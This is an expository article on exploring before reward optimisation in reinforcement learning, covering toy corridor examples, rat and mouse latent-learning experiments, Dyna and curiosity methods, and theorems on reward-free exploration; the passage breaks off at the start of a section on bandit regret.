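# Exploration Before Reward Optimisation in Reinforcement Learning

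## What it means to explore before optimising reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The reward is a number the environment returns after an action, such as the points scored in a game or a 1 when a robot's gripper closes on the right object. In the usual set-up, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment or the task and learns everything in pursuit of reward.

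Exploring before optimising reward means letting the agent act for a while with no task, keeping something from that period, and then training on reward. Researchers have tried this order in toy mazes, with simulated robots, in video games, and more recently with language models that operate websites and software tools. They hope that the early period will make reward training faster, or will help the trained agent perform well in situations it never trained on. That hope covers several different benefits, and an experiment can confirm one without testing the others.

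### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 2 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. One cell is the goal, and entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, called an episode. The cell the agent occupies is its state, and a move is an action. A transition is one step of experience, made up of a state, the action the agent took in it, and the state that followed. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In a corridor this small, the policy can be a list of actions, one for each cell, but in most of the work discussed below it is a neural network.

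The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with each step of delay shrinking later rewards by a discount factor γ. For an agent that acts as well as possible from then on, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard equation, which for a corridor without randomness reduces to Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′). In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state. With the goal at cell 4 and γ = 0.9, the corridor looks like this:

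| Cell | Left leads to | Right leads to | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | episode over | episode over |

The "leads to" columns list the ten transitions. Together they form a world model, the part of an agent that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can fill in these columns without any reward, in as few as ten moves. Starting from cell 2, moving three left, five right and two left tries every transition once and returns the agent to cell 2. The agent can then reach cell 4 using either half of the table. It can choose the action with the larger value in each row, or it can use the transitions to search backwards from the goal, finding that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 and moving right from cell 2 leads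 to cell 3.

Suppose the goal moves to cell 0. All ten transitions still hold, and the same backward search gives left, left. But the correct values at cell 2 are now 0.90 for left and 0.73 for right, the reverse of the old entries, so an agent that follows the old ones walks to cell 4 and pushes against the wall. It turns round only after missing the reward often enough to lower those entries. The transitions do not contain the new goal's location, so the agent has to be told it or look for it.

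Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, ran a simulation of this kind on a larger grid with a cliff along one edge, and moved the goal at episode 40. An agent that planned with a learned world model changed its route rapidly. An agent that relied on learned state values had no way to do this, even though it had a correct model of single steps. Jensen gave the planner the new reward function at the switch, so the simulation tests how reusable transitions are once the goal is known, but not how the agent would find the goal.

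Some forms of knowledge fall in between, such as the successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future under its present policy. Multiplying the table by a new set of rewards immediately gives new values. But the table depends on the policy the agent has followed, so what the agent can reuse depends a good deal on what it has tried. If the corridor agent had always walked right, its expected visits to cell 0 from cell 2 would be zero, and a reward placed in cell 0 would not change the value computed for cell 2. Similarly, in Jensen's simulations, an agent that had learned to turn right first could not adapt to a large reward in the bottom left corner.

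When an agent tries an action it knows little about, it may give up reward it could have earned from one it already rates highly. This is the exploration-exploitation trade-off. A crude and common compromise, ε-greedy, takes a random action with small probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. In a grid with one goal worth 20 and another worth 50, Jensen found that some randomness could make the agent more likely to discover the better goal. Beside the cliff, where a fall subtracts 100 from the score, more randomness only lowered the score. An exploration stage lets the agent do much of its experimenting when no task reward is at stake.

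Something still has to steer the agent during that period. Usually it is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. One form pays 1/√N for an action the agent has tried N times in that state, so that the tenth visit earns about a third of what the first did. (Reward shaping is a different device: a designer adds extra reward to the task reward in order to guide learning.)

### The same terms for language models

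When the agent is a language model, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action and the model as the policy. Work on agents usually treats a larger unit as the action, such as a click or a command, and the state is the text of a web page or the output of a tool.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given text, token by token. When the text is an expert's demonstrations, the model learns what the expert did in each state but not what other actions would have led to. SFT can also train a model to predict its environment. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model propose alternatives to an expert's actions, executed them, and recorded the text the environment returned. They then trained the model to predict that text. Imitation minimises −log π(a | s), where a is the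 expert's action in state s. The prediction objective minimises −log p(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the state that follows an action a. The same network is trained on both objectives, so the policy contains the world model, and neither objective includes a reward.

Two algorithms for reward training recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO alternates between collecting attempts with the current policy and updating the policy to make actions more likely if they did better than a learned value function predicted. It clips the objective so that changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value does not improve the objective further. That fraction was 20 per cent in the paper's best-scoring setting.

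*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses no value function and instead scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same task. These groups of attempts can be small. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports sampling 16 answers per question.

Success rates for these models are usually reported as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimator. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts are correct, so the formula gives 0.25 for pass@1 and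 about 0.95 for pass@10.

How often a model already solves a task matters for GRPO, which learns by comparing scores within a group of attempts at the same task. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains that if every attempt in a group fails, or every one succeeds, the scores are equal and the group provides no gradient, apart from a term that keeps the model near its starting point. A model that solves a task a quarter of the time will almost always succeed at least once in a group of 16. If it solves the task only 1 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups will contain no successes.

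### Three claims that often travel together

*Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists visual representations, exploratory policies, reusable skills and logged data as possible products of an exploration stage, and also discusses learned world models. There are three main arguments for including this stage.

The discovery claim is that early exploration finds rewards the agent would otherwise miss. A five-cell corridor is too small to show this, because almost any behaviour reaches the goal by chance. In a corridor of 1,001 cells, a random walker that starts in the middle needs 250,000 moves on average to reach either end, while a systematic explorer visits both within 1,500. Language models face the same problem when no attempt at a hard task succeeds. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the training method DAPO filters out such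 tasks, so the model learns nothing from them.

If exploration helps by discovering the reward, an agent trained on reward alone should seldom or never reach it, while an agent that explores first should reach it. The advantage of exploring should then shrink when experimenters give the agent that hasn't explored a successful route or start it near the goal. *Go-Explore* (2019) comes close to a pure case because its first phase uses no neural network, so that phase cannot help by producing better network weights. In the first phase, the agent returns to places it has already reached and takes random actions from there. Network training begins only in the second phase.

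The knowledge claim is that exploration yields an understanding of the environment that serves any later reward. In the corridor, that understanding is the table of ten transitions, and theorems on reward-free exploration quantify how much data such a table needs. The natural test is to change the reward and keep everything else fixed. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) trains agents for 10,000 episodes with the reward in one place, then moves it and trains them for 10,000 more. Psychologists also run the converse test, changing the transitions and keeping the rewards fixed. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that people adapted to both kinds of change but did significantly better when only the rewards had changed, which suggests that they use a mixture of a full world model and something like the successor representation.

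The distinction still holds when the agent learns features instead of filling in a table. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports grid experiments in which features that predicted future rewards under arbitrary actions helped an agent solve a second task with less data than a planner working from a plain table. Features that predicted the first task's values transferred poorly because they captured only that task's best policy. A convincing test of the knowledge claim also needs a new reward that every agent can find easily, since otherwise differences in finding the reward could explain the result.

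The starting-point claim is that exploration may leave the network's weights where reward training progresses faster or reaches higher final performance, even if the exploration data is discarded. To test this, experimenters would keep only the weights, run reward training from them, and compare the result with identical reward training on a network that had received an equal amount of some other training. Zhang and colleagues came close to this design. Where rewards were available, reward training from their early-experience checkpoints produced substantially stronger agents than reward training from imitation alone.

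The benefit of better starting weights is hard to separate from that of discovery, because better weights also produce behaviour that finds more reward. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) compares pretrained policies with a policy trained from scratch, in a world of two small rooms joined by a one-cell passage. The paper attributes its method's learning signal to frequent visits to the goal and the variety of transitions the policy collects, which means the pretrained weights help by improving discovery. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), agents first learn to seek states from which their actions have the most influence over the future, and then face a task that differs only in its reward function. Changing only the reward suits a test of knowledge, but the agents carry over a policy, so the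 experiment doesn't separate the value of knowledge from that of a better starting point. For language models, a sharper test of the starting point would match two models on pass@k before reward training and check whether one still finished ahead.

### When the exploring happens

Papers use "exploration" for things that happen at four different times. An exploration stage comes before reward training and does not use the task reward. The corridor agent that makes its ten moves before anyone names a goal is in this stage.

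Ordinary exploration happens during reward training, and includes ε-greedy moves and the optional bonus in PPO for keeping the policy's choices varied. It can improve generalisation by itself. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a 5-by-5 grid from one starting corner and tested them from another, with the same goal. Agents that explored by ε-greedy and agents that favoured actions they had seldom tried both learned the training route quickly. From the new corner, the ε-greedy agents did worse and their results varied widely between runs, while the others reliably found the best route. Since the goal never moved, this does not support the knowledge claim. The agents that favoured seldom-tried actions had learned correct values for the same reward in parts of the grid that the training route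 skips.

Each training episode can also begin with exploration. In *Explore-Go* (2024), a separate exploring policy acts for a random number of steps, up to a fixed limit, and PPO then takes over from the state the agent has reached. This spreads out the starting positions. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) explain why this might help, using a small example in which each training level has its own background colour and starting position. Along the best routes the colour predicts the right move perfectly, so a network can learn to follow the colour. Once the agent also visits the other positions, colour alone no longer predicts the right move. Here exploration improves the data for reward training itself, and the agent needs no separate store of transitions. The kind of extra data matters, though. When Weltevrede and colleagues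 added random transitions to the training data of a value-based agent, it generalised slightly better but its value estimates became less accurate. An agent that started its episodes with exploration generalised better still, and its value errors stayed low.

Finally, an agent can explore at deployment, after training has ended. Suppose the goal may be at either end of the corridor and the agent does not know which. An agent with a good policy walks to one end and, if it finds nothing, remembers this and turns back. Its weights stay fixed, and it stores the new information in memory. Murphy notes that policies with memory typically do not plan to gather information in this way, although the behaviour can arise through meta-learning, which is training across many environments so that the agent learns how to adapt. This skill differs from a stored map of the training corridor, which may not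 help in a building with another layout.

An agent that has had an exploration stage normally keeps exploring during reward training, so a fair comparison is with an agent that also explores well while it learns from reward. The comparison should also count the steps from the exploration stage towards the first agent's total, since an agent with ten thousand extra steps might do better merely because it has had more practice.

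## Early experiments with rats and with learning programs

Psychologists tested a version of the knowledge claim with rats in the 1920s. In the usual experiment, a hungry rat entered a maze once a day and wandered until it reached the food at the far end. Over the days it made fewer errors, meaning entries into blind alleys. Stimulus-response theories, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes as the bedrock of psychology at the time, explained the improvement as a growing connection between what the rat sensed at a junction and the turn it made there. Many of these theorists held that food strengthened this connection. If so, a rat that never finds food in the maze should learn little about it.

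### Adding the food late

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of rats at Berkeley through a maze with six choice points. The first group found food at the end every day, the second only from day seven, and the third from day three. For the first six days, the second group ate in the home cage about two hours after each run. In *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a review of this literature, Croake (1973) reports that the second group entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once these rats had found food in the maze, their errors fell almost immediately to nearly the level of the first group.

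Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of 14 T-junctions. One group always found food, one never did, and the third found it from day 11. In the published curves, the third group averaged roughly seven errors on day 11, before the rats had eaten in the maze, and roughly three on day 12, about the same as the group that had always found food.

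After one meal, these rats performed as well as others that had eaten in the maze eleven times. If food strengthened correct turns a little at a time, one meal should have produced about one day's improvement. Blodgett called this latent learning. The rats had learned where the blind alleys were while they had little reason to avoid them. Tolman proposed that they had built a cognitive map of the maze. In the corridor example, they had already filled in the "leads to" columns, and they learned from the meal where the goal was.

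These rats had a true exploration stage, and by day 12 every group had made the same number of runs, so extra practice cannot explain the result. But the late-fed rats did little more than catch up. The experiment shows that rats could learn as much from unrewarded runs as from rewarded ones, but not that exploring first is better.

### Hidden rewards and mixed replications

Behaviourists answered that food is not the only reward in a maze. A rat may also find relief in leaving a dead end or returning to its cage after a run. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale used this idea to explain the rats' learning without a map, and Philip Jensen sets out their explanation in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957). Unrewarded runs leave the rat with a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct turn than of entering the blind alley. The first meal then attaches a drive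 for food to the sights and smells of the maze. In this theory, the tendency to act is habit strength multiplied by drive. If the two habits have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, raising the drive from 1 to 5 increases the difference between the tendencies from 0.1, which hardly shows in behaviour, to 0.5, and the rat suddenly makes fewer errors.

This explanation requires a small preference for the correct path before any food appears, and there is evidence of one. Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats gradually made somewhat fewer errors. In 1951 MacCorquodale and Meehl let food-deprived rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it. Croake reports that after two days the rats were already avoiding the blind alleys.

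Donald Thistlethwaite's review of the same year, which listed 76 references, sorted the experiments into four designs. The tallies in the first two rows below come from Croake, and the judgement in the last two rows comes from Philip Jensen.

| What the rats did first | What changed at the test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the maze repeatedly for little or no reward | Food appeared | Six studies for latent learning, two against |
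| Roamed the empty maze freely | Food appeared | Nine for, two against |
| Ran a maze containing food or water they did not want | They became hungry or thirsty | Highly contradictory |
| Ran hungry or thirsty past a reward for the other need | The need switched | Highly contradictory |

Croake suggests that the two failures in the first row occurred because the rats were both hungry and thirsty but were given dry food, whereas Blodgett had used wet mash. This explanation came after the results were known. The tally in the second row is generous because it includes a study whose difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

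Free roaming allows a better control group. In 1931 Haney gave rats 72 hours in a maze over four nights, while control rats spent the nights in a rectangular passage without blind alleys. Once food was introduced, the rats that had explored the maze began with half as many errors as the controls and kept an advantage for all 18 days. Buxton (1940) also varied where rats entered and left the maze, so that the food box could not become attractive merely because runs ended there. These rats still found their way to the food.

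Seward's 1949 experiment is harder to explain by habit and drive alone. Rats explored a T-shaped maze for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth, after a last short exploration, Seward put each rat directly into one of the two end boxes, where it found food, and then moved it to the start. Most rats went to the side where they had found food, while rats that had not explored did no better than chance. The rats had never run to food in that maze, and a general increase in drive would have multiplied the habits of turning left and right equally. Tolman and Gleitman ran the reverse test in the same year. Their rats learned a maze with food in both end boxes, then received a shock in one of the boxes after both had been moved to another room. Back in the maze, 22 of 25 rats avoided that side. This is the kind of test needed for the knowledge claim, because the value of one place had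 changed while the layout had not.

Philip Jensen's own experiments count against the idea that exploring rats learn a map. In a maze with blind alleys, six hours of exploration reduced later errors, as in Haney's study. But rats that had explored only the correct path, with the alleys blocked off, did no better than controls once the alleys were open. Exploration also gave no advantage in a maze of loops with no dead ends. Philip Jensen concluded that exploring rats mostly tire of dead ends and learn to avoid them. A defender of maps could reply that a map would help little in the loop maze, where many routes reach the food. The blocked-alley result is harder for a defender of maps to explain, because those rats had walked the whole correct route and should have gained something from knowing it.

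The experiments are good evidence that rats learn something reusable without food, but much weaker evidence of what they learn. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory textbooks and counts it as an error to say that the experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary, or that behaviourists could not explain them. Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist, responded to such results by adding a term to his theory for the pull of an expected reward. Tolman's strongest evidence for maps came from a separate experiment, the sunburst maze, in which rats that had learned a roundabout path seemed to pick a direct shortcut when that path was closed. According to the meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, that result replicates poorly and there is little evidence of shortcutting.

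### Mice left alone for a night

The old experiments recorded a few runs a day, with an experimenter handling the animal each time. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, instead opened a tunnel from a mouse's cage to a dark maze and filmed it for seven hours. The maze branched six times, giving 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. For ten thirsty mice, one dead end supplied a drop of water at most every 90 seconds. Another ten had water at home and received none in the maze. (One of these barely entered, and the researchers excluded it.)

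All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. The route from the entrance requires six correct choices among three options each, and after about ten rewards the rate of wrong turns fell to roughly a third. By contrast, a mouse that must turn a wheel to the right when a light appears on the left needs about 10,000 trials before its performance at this two-way choice levels off.

The mice explored the maze whether or not it offered a reward. Both groups spent nearly half the night in it and covered the dead ends almost twice as efficiently as a random walker. Good coverage did not require a map, because a simulated walker with four turning habits copied from the mice, such as a tendency to alternate left and right, reached about 87 per cent of their efficiency.

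Some behaviour does suggest that the mice learned the layout without a water reward. On their first trip into the maze, most mice went to a dead end and then walked straight back out, usually by a different route. But the thirsty mice explored and collected water during the same hours, and the others never received water in the maze, so neither group went through Blodgett's sequence of exploring first and finding a reward later. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, modelled learning in a similar labyrinth, and their results suggest that much of this learning happens before the first reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could still learn the task, but they learned it later, mainly because they explored inefficiently.

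*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* comes closer to a true exploration stage. Mice explored a new arena before meeting any threat, and when one came they tended to take the shortest route to shelter. How an animal explores also matters for later learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* cites older work in which the design of the unrewarded exposure significantly changed how rats later learned about a reward. This would make sense if the rats stored something like the successor representation, which depends on where the animal usually goes.

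### Dyna and imagined experience

In papers of 1990 and 1991, Richard Sutton described Dyna, a program that learns a world model and uses it to get more out of each real step. In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent repeats four operations:

1. It takes an action a in its current state s, usually the best-rated one, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves the value Q(s, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).
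3. It records that action a in state s led to r and s′.
4. It picks n recorded state-action pairs at random and applies the update in step 2 to each, using the recorded outcome as if it had just happened.

Suppose an agent walks from cell 2 to cell 4 of the corridor for the first time, with all values at zero, γ = 0.9 and each update setting a move's value equal to its target. The move from cell 2 earns nothing and leads to a cell whose value is still 0, so its value stays at 0. The move from cell 3 earns 1, so its value becomes 1. In step 4, a single replay of the recorded move from cell 2 then raises that move's value to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct. Without step 4, the agent would have to pass through cell 2 again to learn that right is a good move there.

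Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), reports the effect in a maze of 47 open cells, where the shortest route takes 14 steps. An agent with no replay needed about 25 episodes to reach its best performance, one with 5 replays per real step needed about five, and one with 50 needed about three. Replay reduced the experience needed but not the computation, since the agent with 50 replays makes 51 updates per real step and the agent with no replay makes one.

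Dyna-Q seeks reward from the first step, with no separate exploration stage, and explores by occasionally taking a random action. Its first episode nevertheless resembles Blodgett's experiment. All the agents wandered for about 1,700 steps before they found the goal, and replay changed nothing during that time because every value was still zero. Once an agent found the reward, replay could spread the reward's value through the transitions the agent had already recorded.

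Because a Dyna agent mostly goes where it expects reward, its model of other places can go out of date. In another of the textbook's mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and the ordinary agent never found it. A modified agent found it by adding a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for an action during replay, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action and κ is a small constant. This bonus is an early intrinsic reward, though the agent pursued it alongside the task reward rather than beforehand.

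### Curiosity and directed exploration

Jürgen Schmidhuber went further and gave the agent a reason to build a model even when it had no task. An early proposal rewarded the agent for prediction error, so that it would seek out whatever its model got wrong. But some things can never be predicted. Suppose one cell of the corridor contains a coin that flips at random. The best prediction is always 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25, so an agent rewarded for error will keep watching the coin forever.

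*Curious model-building control systems* (1991) instead rewarded improvement in prediction. The coin then gives no reward, because the prediction error never falls. A lamp that is always on gives reward until the agent has learned to predict it. If the first prediction is 0.5, the error falls from 0.25 to 0 and the rewards add up to 0.25, however long the agent stays. After that, the agent does better to look elsewhere. In an artificial environment with some randomness, Schmidhuber's system could build a better model than one trained by random search. The system explored without a task reward, but the experiment compared model quality and did not test whether later reward training went faster. Xie and colleagues place this work among the origins of intrinsic reward. The field has since grown, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares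 24 intrinsic-reward objectives.

Sebastian Thrun's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (1992) examined how long exploration has to take. It distinguished undirected exploration, which relies on random actions, from directed exploration, which uses a memory of what the agent has done. One directed rule counts visits to each state and scores an action by dividing the count for the current state by the expected count for the next one. If the corridor agent has visited cell 1 once, cell 2 four times and cell 3 four times, then moving left from cell 2 scores 4 and moving right scores 1. To apply this rule, the agent needs a world model that predicts where each action leads.

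Directed exploration can be much faster than undirected exploration. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a row of 21 cells, where moving right advances it one cell and moving left sends it back to the start. An agent that moves at random needs 20 consecutive moves right to reach the other end, which takes about two million moves on average. An agent that tries each action once in every cell, walking back whenever it is sent to the start, gets there in 230 moves. Thrun proved that in environments without randomness the counting rule keeps learning time polynomial in the number of states, including in many cases where undirected exploration takes exponential time.

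Thrun's scores could also include a weighted term for the value of an action. The agent only explores when the weight is zero, and also collects reward when it is positive. Much of Thrun's report is about how to balance exploration and reward. The theorem therefore supports directed exploration, whether or not it happens in a separate stage before the agent seeks reward.

### The limits of small mazes

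Small mazes suit these questions because an experimenter can list every transition, work out the best route, and change the reward or a wall without changing anything else. A complete model of a small maze is also easy to build. Sutton and Barto's maze has fewer than 200 combinations of cell and move, and an agent that doesn't yet know the route could try most of them in its first 1,700 steps.

These programs also learned and acted in the same maze, so their results cannot show whether early exploration helps in a new one. Researchers also cannot test the starting-point claim with a table of values, because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. Training a neural network on one prediction, by contrast, can change how it responds to many other states, and researchers later studied this possibility in simulated maze agents with predictive networks. A robot with a camera, or a language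 model reading web pages, seldom encounters exactly the same state twice, so a table with one row per state would stay almost empty however long the agent explored.

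## Mathematical results on exploring without a reward

Thrun's proof of polynomial learning time covered environments in which an action always has the same result. Where results vary, as when a robot's wheel slips, an agent has to try each action many times to learn how often each outcome follows. Until the late 1990s, proofs for such environments guaranteed only that an agent would act optimally after unlimited experience.

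### Proofs that systematic exploration suffices

An algorithm called E3, for "explicit explore or exploit", gave the first finite guarantee. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that with high probability its return comes within ε of the best achievable. The number of actions it needs is polynomial in the number of states, in 1/ε and in T, the time a good policy takes to approach its long-run average reward. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the number of actions by some fixed factor, whereas doubling the length of Thrun's row of cells roughly squares the number of actions needed to explore it at random.

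E3 counts what each action has led to and keeps exploring as long as it can gain information at a reasonable rate. Once it no longer can, any parts of the environment it hasn't learned must be hard to reach, so the best policy in its learned model is nearly the best in the real environment.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) reaches a similar guarantee without choosing explicitly between exploring and exploiting. The agent starts with an optimistic model in which every untried action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever, and it always follows the best policy under its current model. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces that action's entry in the model with the observed frequencies and plans again. Following the model must either earn nearly the best possible reward or take the agent somewhere it has yet to learn about, and the number of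 entries to learn is limited.

The number of tries that counts as "often enough" can be very large. With N states and a maximum reward R, the proof uses a threshold of about (4NTR/ε)³ tries for each action. For a five-state corridor with T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is eight billion tries per action, although one would be enough. The theorem is much more informative about how the number of tries grows than about how long to explore in practice.

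Both agents see rewards throughout. R-max explores because unfamiliar places might give more reward, so an agent already getting close to the maximum reward has little reason to look further. The proofs support the discovery claim, since systematic exploration finds the reward in reasonable time, but they do not show that a separate stage without rewards is needed.

### Learning a model before the reward exists

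Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied that separate stage directly. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and observes no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from its records alone. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state s and each step h of an episode, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward, which yields policies that reach s about as reliably as possible.
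2. It alters these policies so that they take a random action on arriving at s.
3. It pools the policies for all states and steps. For many further episodes it picks one at random, follows it and records the transitions.
4. It estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to s′ by dividing the number of times this happened by the number of times it tried a in s.
5. For each reward function it later receives, it computes a policy in the estimated model.

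A single model can be used to estimate a policy's value under any reward function, because a bound on the model's prediction error also bounds the error in value. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most η in total, wherever the agent is. Its forecast of where the agent will be is then off by at most η after one step, 2η after two steps, and so on. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the forecast of a policy's total reward over H steps is off by at most η · H(H − 1)/2. For H = 10 and η = 0.001, that is 0.045 out of a possible 10. The calculation uses only the range of the reward, so the same bound holds for every policy and every reward function in that range.

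If a model accurately predicts the value of every policy, a planner can use it to choose a good policy. Suppose each prediction is within ε = 0.02 of the true value, and the best policy has a true value of 0.80. Its predicted value is then at least 0.78. A planner that gets within 0.02 of the highest predicted value returns a policy with a predicted value of at least 0.76, and therefore a true value of at least 0.74. In general, when the planner's error is also at most ε, the chosen policy is at most 3ε worse than the best one.

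The agent cannot learn every transition this accurately, because it may hardly ever reach some states. Jin and colleagues therefore require good data only on states that some policy reaches with more than a tiny probability. The other states can barely change a policy's total reward.

### The price of preparing for anything

With S states and A actions, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and a second term. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. Learning a policy for one known reward takes about H²SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many.

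The extra factor of S appears even when the agent makes only one decision. Suppose each action leads at random to one of S = 100 states, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the agent knows these rewards, it only has to estimate the average reward of each action. By a standard inequality, ln(2K/p)/(2ε²) tries of an action are enough to estimate its average under K different reward functions, all to within ε, with at most a probability p that any estimate fails. For ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, one reward function takes about 184 tries and a list of 100 takes about 415. If the reward in each state can be either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions, and covering them all takes about 3,650 tries. The extra factor of S arises because the number of tries grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions, and the logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is proportional to 100, the number of states.

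The calculation also suggests that preparing for a short list of tasks should take relatively few episodes, even if the agent sees the list only after exploring. This is called task-agnostic exploration. Jin and colleagues left open whether about SA/ε² episodes would be enough for it. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this number is enough, apart from powers of H and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

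For 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, logarithms and the horizon, the costs in episodes are:

| Number of tasks | Explore anew for each known reward | Explore once for a list fixed in advance | Explore once for any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 10 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 100 | 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 40,000,000 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

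Exploring for any reward becomes worthwhile only after about S tasks, here 100, while exploring for a fixed list becomes worthwhile at around the second task. Most agents will never face 100 unrelated rewards, so the third column is usually the fairer guide. The stronger guarantee, which covers any reward, matters when a designer looks at the agent's behaviour, rewrites the reward and tries again, because a reward chosen after seeing the data was not on any list fixed in advance.

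These figures make the reward-free algorithm look more efficient than it has been proven to be. The proven bound on the amount of experience it needs grows with H⁵, and the bound's second term, of order S⁴AH⁷/ε, is larger than the S² term until ε falls below 1/(S²H²), which is one in a million for 100 states and 10 steps. The S² rate therefore applies only at very high accuracy. The extra factor of S, however, comes from randomness. In the corridor of five cells, where nothing is random, ten moves are enough to prepare for any reward.

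### Linear models and the right kind of features

A tabular model treats each state as unrelated to the others. A linear model describes each state and action by d features, which the agent is given, and assumes that the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of those features. The agent can then use experience in one state to learn about others with similar features.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proved that in such models, about d³H⁶/ε² episodes of reward-free exploration are enough, regardless of the number of states. The agent follows an intrinsic reward that is high where the features are unfamiliar. When each state-action pair has its own feature, as in a table, this reward is proportional to 1/√(N + 1) after N tries of that pair, which is nearly the same as the count bonus described earlier.

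Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, reduced the sample complexity to about d²H⁵/ε². They also proved that the hardest linear models require at least d²H²/ε² even when the agent knows the reward from the start. Hiding the reward therefore increases the worst-case sample complexity by at most a factor that depends on the horizon H. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 40,000, regardless of the number of states.

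The penalty disappears because learning from a known reward can take just as much data in these models. A tabular model is a linear model with d = SA, so in the 100-state example d²/ε² is 16 million, which is more than any of the figures for ten tasks in the table above. A linear model reduces the data needed when a few features describe many states.

The features also have to describe how the environment works. Wang and colleagues studied features that are only guaranteed to express the best action values for whatever reward arrives later. With such features, reward-free exploration can take exponentially many episodes, even in environments without randomness, where an agent that knows the reward can learn in polynomially many. The grid experiments with successor features were consistent with this result.

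In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, Henaff (2019) used a method that does not need counts. The agent keeps a set of models that all fit its experience so far and goes where their predictions disagree most. It then exploits what it has gathered. Henaff proved that the method finds a near-optimal policy using a number of samples polynomial in a measure of the problem's complexity, provided that the agent can represent the true environment and plan perfectly.

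### What a strict separation costs on one task

The theorems so far are about how much experience an agent needs before it has a good policy. If the reward it misses along the way also matters, separating exploration from exploitation is a disadvantage even in the simplest problems. In a two-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that pay random amounts. The regret is the total reward it loses compared with pulling the better lever every time.

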